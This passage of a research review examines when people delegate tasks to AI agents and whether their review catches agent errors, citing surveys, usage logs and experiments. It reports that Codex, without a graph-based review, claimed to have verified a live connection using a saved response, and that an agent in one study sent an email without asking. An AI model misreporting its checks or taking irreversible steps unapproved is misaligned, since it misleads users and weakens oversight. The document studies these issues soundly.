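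Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex and ran five research tasks adapted from documented problems, with and without the graph-based review. In one task without the review, Codex reported that it had verified a connection to an online service, but the check had reused a saved response. With the review, it told the user that the live connection remained untested. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. The researchers chose tasks with known problems and ran each version only once, so the cases show what such a review can do but not how often it succeeds.

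The benchmark tests models as monitors, but doesn't measure whether users make better decisions when they see the monitors' findings. A warning could direct a user to the right line of code, but the lack of one could falsely reassure them. Some users might be wary, since two of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions. They thought it had probably missed some.

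### What helps users find errors and what only reassures them

One way to judge part of a display is to ask whether it would look different if the agent had made a mistake. An outline of the agent's steps usually wouldn't, because agents often follow a sensible plan but get a detail wrong. A tick based on the agent's own account changes only if the agent noticed its mistake. Readers can use a citation to catch a misquoted source, but the citation looks just as convincing if the agent overlooked a better source. These features help people navigate a record, but they may also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

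Three kinds of information do more to expose mistakes. A list of the agent's assumptions shows the user choices they might have made differently, such as which state the family lives in. A note of what the agent couldn't find would have warned the aquarium participants that a price was an estimate. Access to the original page, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place, lets the user check the agent's account against something the agent didn't write. HANSEL can also reveal that evidence is missing. In one case, the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum in Philadelphia without looking anything up, so HANSEL had no evidence pages to display.

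There is still little evidence that these features improve detection. The list of requirements and assumptions did best when each display had different tasks, but in the fairer comparison, adding such a list to the full record didn't help people catch more errors. HANSEL's advantage on wrong answers was two answers out of 28. Each feature also has a limit that better design can't remove. For example, a user who doesn't know that the aquarium has resident prices may read "assumed non-resident" and see nothing wrong.

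There is better evidence that these displays save time. With HANSEL, people checked answers faster without becoming measurably less accurate, which is worthwhile even if they catch no more errors. The danger is that they then check less because they feel more confident. A company that introduces such a display could test for this by occasionally including results it knows are wrong, and comparing how many users accept them with how confident those users feel.

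## Which tasks people say they would delegate, and on what conditions

The second premise is that users who lack confidence in an agent keep critical tasks for themselves. Researchers can examine this by asking people which tasks they would delegate, how much they trust the agent and why they hold back. In their answers, trust is linked to willingness to delegate, but people also give many reasons for keeping a task that have little to do with understanding the agent.

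### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that could explain what people delegate:

- motivation: whether they enjoy the task, want to master it or find it valuable
- difficulty: how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and how confident they are that a person can do it
- risk: how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone would have to answer for it
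- trust: whether they think the AI is able to do the task and would act in their interests, and how much they need it to explain itself

A survey tested the framework on 100 tasks, from reading bedtime stories to diagnosing cancer. Online workers in the United States each rated one task and chose how much of it AI should do, on a four-step scale from nothing to everything. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking an expert to do it. The survey produced 992 usable responses, about ten per task.

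Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for experts' tasks), followed by trust that it would act in the person's interests (0.48 and 0.52). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Neither risk nor motivation had a statistically significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. On average, people did not prefer full automation for any task.

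The need for explanations did not correlate with willingness either. This doesn't necessarily count against the argument, because the question was about how much people needed to know the AI's reasons, and they had no actual agent to understand. A person who needs explanations and expects to get them may be as willing to delegate as someone who needs none. People tended to want explanations more for risky tasks.

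Motivation can still matter for particular tasks. Respondents wanted to keep more control over reading bedtime stories to their child than over scheduling a business meeting, although they considered the meeting riskier. They also found the stories more rewarding (4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the meeting). Each of these averages comes from only about five people.

### What people would hand over in everyday life

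In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI, and 62% viewed it positively. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

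| Area | One of the five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Managing medication | 1.95 |
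| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the averages are within half a point of each other, but people's answers differed within each area. In personal finance, people said they would give AI the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in 19%.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to willingness with the others held constant. People who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale scored 0.47 points higher on how much of the task they wanted it to do. At that rate, the 0.83-point gap in average trust between travel and mental health would account for 0.39 points of the 0.89-point gap in willingness. Willingness was also higher among people who had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or wanted AI to take the lead in a team with a human. It was lower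 among those who feared automation would make their life less fulfilling.

The results for high stakes are harder to interpret. After the statistical model adjusted for trust and area of life, people's willingness to delegate a task did not depend on how much it affected their own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about. But if people distrust AI with mental health because mistakes there are serious, those adjustments would hide part of the effect of the stakes.

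The second premise also implies that low trust should discourage delegation more when a task is critical. Neither Wheeler and colleagues nor Lubars and Tan tested whether the link between trust and willingness to delegate grows stronger as the stakes rise.

Wheeler and colleagues measured trust but did not vary or test participants' understanding of what an agent did. Participants read a description of a task and never saw an agent work. Those who wanted AI to do little or nothing could choose from eight reasons, including serious mistakes, privacy, enjoyment and the need for human judgement. The list did not include difficulty understanding the agent's actions, though people could write in other reasons.

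### Doing the work and having the last word

People who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task also described how it should do the work. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to adjust their health routines autonomously but get their approval for major changes. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work but want to make the final decision themselves.

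The counts support this less strongly than the quotations do. People explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers. In 3.3%, they asked for sources, reasons or proof that the agent had done something. Since the question was open-ended, people may have wanted such control without thinking to mention it.

People were much more cautious when a survey asked directly about agents acting without approval. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a survey by the Sydney market research firm Conjointly, which asked 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 which of ten everyday activities they would let an agent do without checking with them first. Half chose none. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it buy something. In Conjointly's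 survey of 1,385 US adults, 40% would allow none of the ten.

Travel therefore comes first in one survey and close to last in the other. The samples differ, since Conjointly didn't limit its survey to people who had used AI. Wheeler and colleagues' travel tasks also included packing lists and restaurant tips as well as bookings. The questions differ too. Someone may want an agent to find the flight, compare prices and fill in the form, but still want to confirm the booking themselves, which means delegating a critical task without giving the agent much autonomy over it.

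Three-quarters of the Australians would not let an agent add an item to a shopping list unchecked, even though a wrong item would do little harm. Many of them may not want an agent at all, since 51% said they wouldn't consider using one.

### How much autonomy developers grant

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who already delegate work to coding agents, recruiting them in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

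Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents and documentation from 51%, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. This order roughly fits the second premise, but developers disagreed widely about every activity. For example, 13% let the agent work independently even on planning, and 12% supervised it closely on testing.

To compare the two sources of variation, Wu and colleagues modelled each rating as

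rating = overall average + developer's general tendency + activity's general tendency + remainder

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities explained 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). Measured in standard deviations (the square root of variance), ratings varied about 3.6 times as much between developers as between activities.

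Developers may still take the task into account. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error, but also individual patterns, such as one developer who lets an agent write tests but not documentation and another who does the reverse. The categories are also broad. Testing a hobby project and testing a hospital's software count as the same activity, although a fault in the hospital's software could injure someone. The finding shows that the type of activity is a weak predictor of how much autonomy an agent will get, but it doesn't show how much the task's criticality matters.

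*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between kinds of work. The researchers asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI involved. Three language models sorted the answers into five levels of autonomy, and they agreed closely with human coders on a sample. The odds of a developer accepting a higher level were about 0.4 times as high for design and planning as for programming, and about a third as high for work such as mentoring, learning and communication. But the type of work and everything else the researchers measured explained only 7% of the variation in the level developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%.

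Developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy from AI. Enthusiasm for new technology and years of programming experience had no clear link to how much autonomy they accepted.

### Is "observable" what developers ask for?

Wu and colleagues also asked an open-ended question about what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

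| What the developer wanted | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right, checks it and knows the project | 115 (66%) |
| Observable: shows what it does and why, asks instead of guessing, communicates candidly | 61 (35%) |
| Bounded: works within permissions, security safeguards and limits on sensitive data | 60 (34%) |
| Reversible: mistakes can be contained or undone | 34 (19%) |

In total, 104 answers (59%) mentioned at least one of the last three. That figure is a poor measure of the demand for understanding, because a developer can limit or undo an agent's actions without understanding them. The count for "observable" is more relevant, though it includes people who wanted the agent to ask more questions. So at most about a third of the answers support the idea that developers would delegate more if they could see more of what the agent was doing, while two-thirds asked for better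 work.

Developers mentioned observability less often when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Only 13 of 97 answers (13%) mentioned it, while 58 (60%) mentioned reliability. Some of the drop is because this second question asked for a single change. But among the 90 developers who answered both questions, observability fell from 28% to 14%, while reliability came up about equally often in each. Developers seem to care about seeing what an agent does mainly when they imagine supervising it less.

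These wishes may also be connected. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for it to cause "a large, silent failure". Better visibility would make such a failure easier to notice, and limits and rollback would reduce the damage. An agent that rarely failed would reduce the need for all three. Someone who asks for reliability may also have lost confidence after an agent's unexplained mistakes, so it is hard to fully separate the desire for understanding from the desire for better performance in these answers.

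### Other reasons for keeping a task

Whether developers delegate can depend more on how much they expect to gain than on their confidence in the agent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they sometimes work without an agent, 59% said that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. These reasons are closer to the fourth premise than to the second, although the developers may expect to make many corrections because they doubt the agent.

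Another 51% worked alone when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Understanding does affect delegation here, but differently from how Kukreja describes, because these developers want to understand the problem itself. Even a perfectly clear record of the agent's work might not replace solving the problem themselves.

Responsibility also affects what people will delegate. Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately set trust aside and looked at how developers felt about their tasks. Developers who felt one standard deviation more accountable for a task had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work as well as make suggestions. One explained that approving code "puts my name on it". This can be consistent with the second premise, since people who will take the blame may need more confidence before they delegate. But it also means that two developers with the same confidence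 in an agent may delegate differently because only one of them has to answer for the result.

Enjoyment and professional identity mattered later, when developers considered whether to let AI act without their sign-off. Those who identified more with a task had 22% lower odds of allowing this. Some said they liked programming, and a better explanation or a more reliable agent would not change that. But developers who found a task more demanding had 20% higher odds of giving up sign-off, so people may hand over decisions because they are short of energy as well as because they are confident. All these associations are modest and come from one company that strongly encourages AI use.

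For single actions, people seem to care most about whether the action can be undone. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, 20 students used OpenClaw for five tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5). They rated the need to ask at only 2.40 when the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake there could have hurt their grade. The agent only recommended a file, so the student could check it before submitting, but nobody could take back the email.

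All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the message. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job acceptably. A preview might have helped, and 18 of the 20 students wanted one. A clearer record afterwards would not have helped, because the students already knew what the agent had done.

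The comparison doesn't isolate reversibility, because the email also reached another person and the students rated the agent's success lower for it (3.70, compared with 4.80 for the submission check). But the consultancy EY (2026) also found Australians and New Zealanders most open to autonomous AI for routine, reversible tasks. The second premise may therefore be more accurate for critical actions than for critical tasks, because people can delegate nearly all of an important job if they keep the step they couldn't undo.

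### Asking for approval and then not looking

An approval step protects users only if they pay attention to it. Wu and colleagues found that 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

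Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data.

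Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving more without close review for six of the seven types. Developers who worried more about agents' risks were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

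These answers count against the third premise, that users who doubt an agent review its work more, although worrying about security isn't quite the same as having low confidence in the agent's work. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible, and the survey didn't record which commands people had approved. Experiments on approval are needed to find out whether closer attention would have caught faulty actions.

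People sometimes accept an agent's work even when they understand it poorly. Of the developers surveyed, 46% worried that they would have to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own. Yet half sometimes approved code without fully understanding it, to avoid spending time rewriting it. Many of those who did so probably lacked confidence as well as understanding.

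Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding, and half reported both. The hardest activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, which 59% rated very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it more demanding to handle approval requests, or to monitor agents while doing other tasks, were also somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand.

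### What people say and what they do

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes research in which 74% of consumers trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. Someone could cite this research as evidence of either high or low confidence.

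Surveys also can't establish that confidence causes delegation. Wheeler and colleagues asked participants how much of a task an agent should do and, a few minutes later, how much they trusted it to complete the task, so anyone who liked the idea of using an agent might give high answers to both. Delegation may also produce confidence. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more, either because good experiences had persuaded them or because they had been keen from the start.

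These surveys partly miss the people who would provide the best evidence for the second premise. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users of agents, which would exclude any developer who gave up on agents after failing to follow their work. None of the surveys showed some people more of an agent's trace than others and then compared what they delegated, so they identify plausible reasons for holding back but can't measure how much more people would delegate if they understood agents better. The answers also describe intentions or remembered habits, which may differ from what usage logs show people delegating once an agent is running on their own files.

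## How users' delegation changes with experience

People may delegate to an agent because its past results were good, whether or not they understood them. This explanation competes with the second premise. For example, a developer who has merged fifty good fixes from an agent may give it the next bug because of that record, without knowing any better how the agent works. Usage logs and experiments with repeated decisions can test this explanation better than surveys of intentions can. But experience usually gives people both a longer record of results and a better understanding of the agent, so their effects are hard to separate.

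### Adoption among developers

Many developers started using agents while they still had doubts about them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives more detail on the April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% of whom used agents. Daily use had risen from 14% to 37% since the 2025 survey. Doubts changed more slowly, with the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents falling from 57% to 47%, and the share for security from 56% to 44%. Most respondents kept some control, since 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot.

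People who use AI more often seem to distrust it less. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a survey in which 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Trust could be a result or a cause of frequent use.

Stack Overflow's annual survey may not represent all developers because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). But other data also point to rapid growth. The share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

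### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code to show how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. Each session consists of turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
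|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

The two rows have different units. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's later study of expertise. If interruptions were independent of each other, newer users would interrupt at least once in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of such sessions, and experienced users in 1 − 0.91⁴ = 31%. Most sessions in both groups would have no interruptions, which fits the interpretation in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

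As users gain experience, they can use automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often, because they may now have to interrupt actions they would once have refused. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that the user wants to keep. A new user who approves each action can refuse the request. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval has to notice the command and stop the agent. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

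The figures from the logs are averages over all users with similar experience, so some experienced users may approve everything without looking while others interrupt often. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. For example, if newer users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained twelve, a rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

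Other explanations could account for part of the change:

- Claude Code's default settings at the time required manual approval, so some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to switch it on. Many new users have started with automated review since August 2026, which changes what a similar comparison would mean today.
- The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026 had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually keen on agents from the beginning, and people who gave up in frustration never reached 750 sessions.
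- Users with many sessions made their latest decisions later in the period, when they may have had better models.
- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input and so cause more interruptions.

Anthropic found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns grew gradually instead of jumping when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. But this finding is about how long the agent worked, and approval habits could have changed for different reasons.

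Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people supervising less when results improve. Staff might also have learned to write better instructions, or the agent might have needed less help regardless of their confidence in it.

Users' reasons for interrupting give a rough idea of what they had understood. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A user who corrects an agent mid-task has usually followed at least part of its work. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Difficulty following the agent was not among the five most common reasons, but it may be undercounted because users seldom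 type that they are confused before interrupting.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This drop could still be consistent with the second premise, because complex tasks aren't necessarily critical ones and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Customers may have kept irreversible steps for themselves, or such steps may be rare in software work, which made up nearly half of the sample. The logs don't show which explanation is right because they don't include tasks that people never gave to an agent.

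### Knowing the task

Anthropic's study of expertise comes closest to measuring users' understanding with usage data. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

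A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and a typical expert's to about twelve. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), far less than the raw difference. Experts may be more willing to delegate, or their instructions may just contain more work.

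Sessions also went better when users knew the subject. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

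Someone who knows the subject can understand the problem without knowing what the agent did. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Knowing the subject may help people delegate partly because they can recognise a wrong result without following every step. That would make the agent's track record more informative to them.

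More experienced users sometimes delegate less. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. In the chat product, the longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a task with a bare instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points among people doing the same task and 4 points after further adjustments. Satisfied users are more likely to stay for six months, so learning may explain only part of the difference. Still, the longer-standing users delegated less despite getting better results, which suggests that good results alone don't lead people to delegate more.

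### Muting an agent and adopting its answers

Gor and colleagues' quiz game shows what led people to delegate when they knew little about the agents. Each team had up to three of the 23 expert players and two of the 16 agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and at first did not know how good they were. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

In one phase, players heard clues that became gradually easier, and any human or agent could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost the team 5 and barred everyone on it from answering that question. A team that didn't trust an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. The 387 decisions about delegation were made in this phase.

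An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on topics that agents found hard, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their agents always on, and together these teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have added.

Their timing was worse. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best possible moment, which they could work out only afterwards. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, but the early decisions came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game. The paper reports that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit these figures. The early decisions alone would make the average only 0.18 × 9.8 = 1.8 questions too early, and the late ones would reduce that further.

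In the other phase, the team agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final choice. This produced the 1,440 decisions about adoption. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what the players based their decisions on:

| Basis for the decision | Share |
|---|---|
| The agents agreed with each other | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
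| An agent's explanation | 4.4% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 2.2% |
| An agent's reputation | 2.0% |
| No clear reason | 1.5% |

Reputation had little effect here, perhaps because players could now see the answers themselves. The 4.4% figure may understate the effect of explanations, since people can be swayed by an explanation without mentioning it. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, even though clear reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct.

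Teams made few mistakes overall. According to the published abstract, Gor and colleagues found that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer, and that agents misled them in 1.5% of cases. Teams relied on agents far too little when one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, failing to adopt an available correct answer 60.7% of the time. They relied on agents too much when both agents agreed on a wrong answer, abandoning their own correct answer in more than 10% of those cases.

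The players never learned how the agents worked, yet they became better at telling which one to believe. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams' rate of choosing it rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. This is good evidence that people can delegate based on results. However, the game revealed mistakes almost immediately, while someone who delegates a data analysis may never discover that the agent got it wrong.

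### Reactions to a visible mistake

One agent in the tournament interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90%. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) is the best-known account of such reactions. In their experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

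A user who drops an agent after one error may lose an agent that does the work more accurately than they do. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five tasks, so such a user would probably drop it within a week of daily use.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them fail, because these participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. Aversion also weakens when people can adjust an algorithm's results, so being able to interrupt an agent or edit its work may reduce aversion to agents.

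In Gor and colleagues' game, the teams that muted an agent half a game too early may have overreacted to a few mistakes, but teams much more often tolerated a poor agent for too long. Muting a poor agent is also sensible, so the game doesn't show aversion in the strict sense. Showing that would require comparing how players treat an agent and a human teammate with the same record. Heavy users of Claude Code must have seen it make many mistakes, yet they approve more of its actions automatically, although this group excludes anyone who quit after a bad mistake.

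### Choosing between an agent and the ordinary interface

Most software that offers an agent also lets people do the work themselves. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested which option people choose. The researchers built a website-management program with ordinary menus and forms, plus a chat assistant that could perform the same operations. Each of the 73 undergraduates did 16 short tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had no assistant, another could use it freely, and a third had instructions to rely on it as much as possible.

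| | No assistant | Free choice | Told to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Average time per task | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |
| Average clicks per task | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The assistant saved clicks but no measurable time. Students didn't avoid it for riskier operations. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task both when deleting records and when looking them up, and 0.25 when updating them. The differences between operations were not statistically significant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. Wu and colleagues' survey similarly found bigger differences between developers than between activities. Even in the group that was supposed to rely on the assistant, some students rarely or never used it.

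These results only weakly contradict the premise. Deleting a record in a test system has no consequences for the student, so none of the tasks was truly critical. The number of messages is also a crude measure of delegation, because one student may need three messages for a deletion that another requests in one. Dizon and colleagues suggest that people differ in their general tendency to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust. They also didn't test understanding, and the program showed everyone the result of each successful operation by opening the relevant page.

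### Regret after a successful task

The 20 students who used OpenClaw in Pochampally and colleagues' study weren't fully reassured by good results. They objected to the email the agent sent without asking, which is the main example of delegation regret, but the schedule task produced a milder one. The agent gave students a useful two-day plan and also saved it as a file, which surprised eight of them. One complained that it "failed to mention" the extra file.

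Pochampally and colleagues distinguish this regret from confusion about what the agent did, but the students' ratings leave open the possibility that poor understanding contributed to it. Students rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. The email task scored lowest of the five (3.20 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for finding a document), but with only 20 students, the differences between tasks in these ratings were not statistically significant. Students who had foreseen that the agent would send the email immediately might have worded the request differently.

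The regret seems to have been more about one kind of action than about the agent. If students did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, their average trust fell from 3.90 to 3.10 with the email, the second task, and returned to 3.95 with the next, comparing internships. A lasting aversion to the agent would have lowered the later score too. Afterwards, students largely agreed that they would use such an agent with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5), but nine of the 20 would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

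A good track record may therefore persuade people that an agent is competent without persuading them to let it act alone. All the students were new to agents of this kind and used OpenClaw for less than an hour. Researchers would have to follow them for longer to learn whether they became less cautious, set firmer limits or stopped using it.

### Separating understanding from track record

None of these studies measured both how well people understood an agent's actions and what they delegated next, so we don't yet know how much of delegation is explained by understanding. There is better direct evidence for the effect of an agent's track record. In the quiz game, agents' recent accuracy predicted delegation among players who knew almost nothing about how the agents worked. Understanding probably has a smaller direct effect than track record, at least where people can see whether the result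 is right.

It may have a larger indirect effect, since people judge an agent's record by the mistakes they notice:

apparent success rate = actual success rate + (1 − actual success rate) × share of faults missed

If an agent is right 80% of the time and its user misses 70% of its faults, the agent will seem to the user to be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% of the time. A user who understood the work better and missed only 20% of the faults would think it was right 84% of the time. Better understanding would then make the user less confident in the agent and perhaps less willing to delegate, the opposite of what Kukreja's argument predicts.

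An experiment could separate these effects by varying both the agent's record and whether participants see its trace. Each participant would review ten tasks that an agent had finished. A random half of participants would see a set with nine correct results, and the other half would see a set with six. Within each half, some would see the full trace and others only the results. Everyone would then learn which results were correct, so that seeing the trace couldn't give anyone a more accurate view of the agent's record. After a short test of understanding, participants would choose which tasks to delegate from a new set that included some critical ones.

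If participants shown the same record delegated more critical tasks after seeing the trace, and those who understood the trace best delegated the most, that would support the second premise. If only the record mattered, seeing the trace would not change their choices. In a second version of the experiment, participants would not know which results were right. If the trace affected delegation only in that version, understanding would matter mainly because it helps people find mistakes.

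The experiment would need far more people than most studies so far. If 50% of participants without the trace delegated a given critical task, and 60% of those who saw the trace did, researchers would need about 780 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

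## Whether human review catches an agent's errors

According to the third premise, users who lack confidence in an agent add review. The review helps them only if it finds faults; otherwise it wastes their time. Researchers can measure how often reviewers find faults by planting some. In their experiments, people missed many faults while feeling sure of their verdict, and doubt about the agent was only one influence on how closely they checked.

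### Silent defects in short programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each task, the participant asked the agent to write one function, and it edited the file directly. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could move on only when these passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

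Of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct in two, had a fault that made the checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in two. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they succeeded. In the first three tasks, for example, average confidence was 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a failure.

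In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards such a test in each task with a silent defect:

| How far the review got | Tasks |
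|---|---|
| Only the required checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| A test of a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
| Defect noticed but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the study required. The most common reason their review failed was that they weren't checking for any particular error. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what those cases were.

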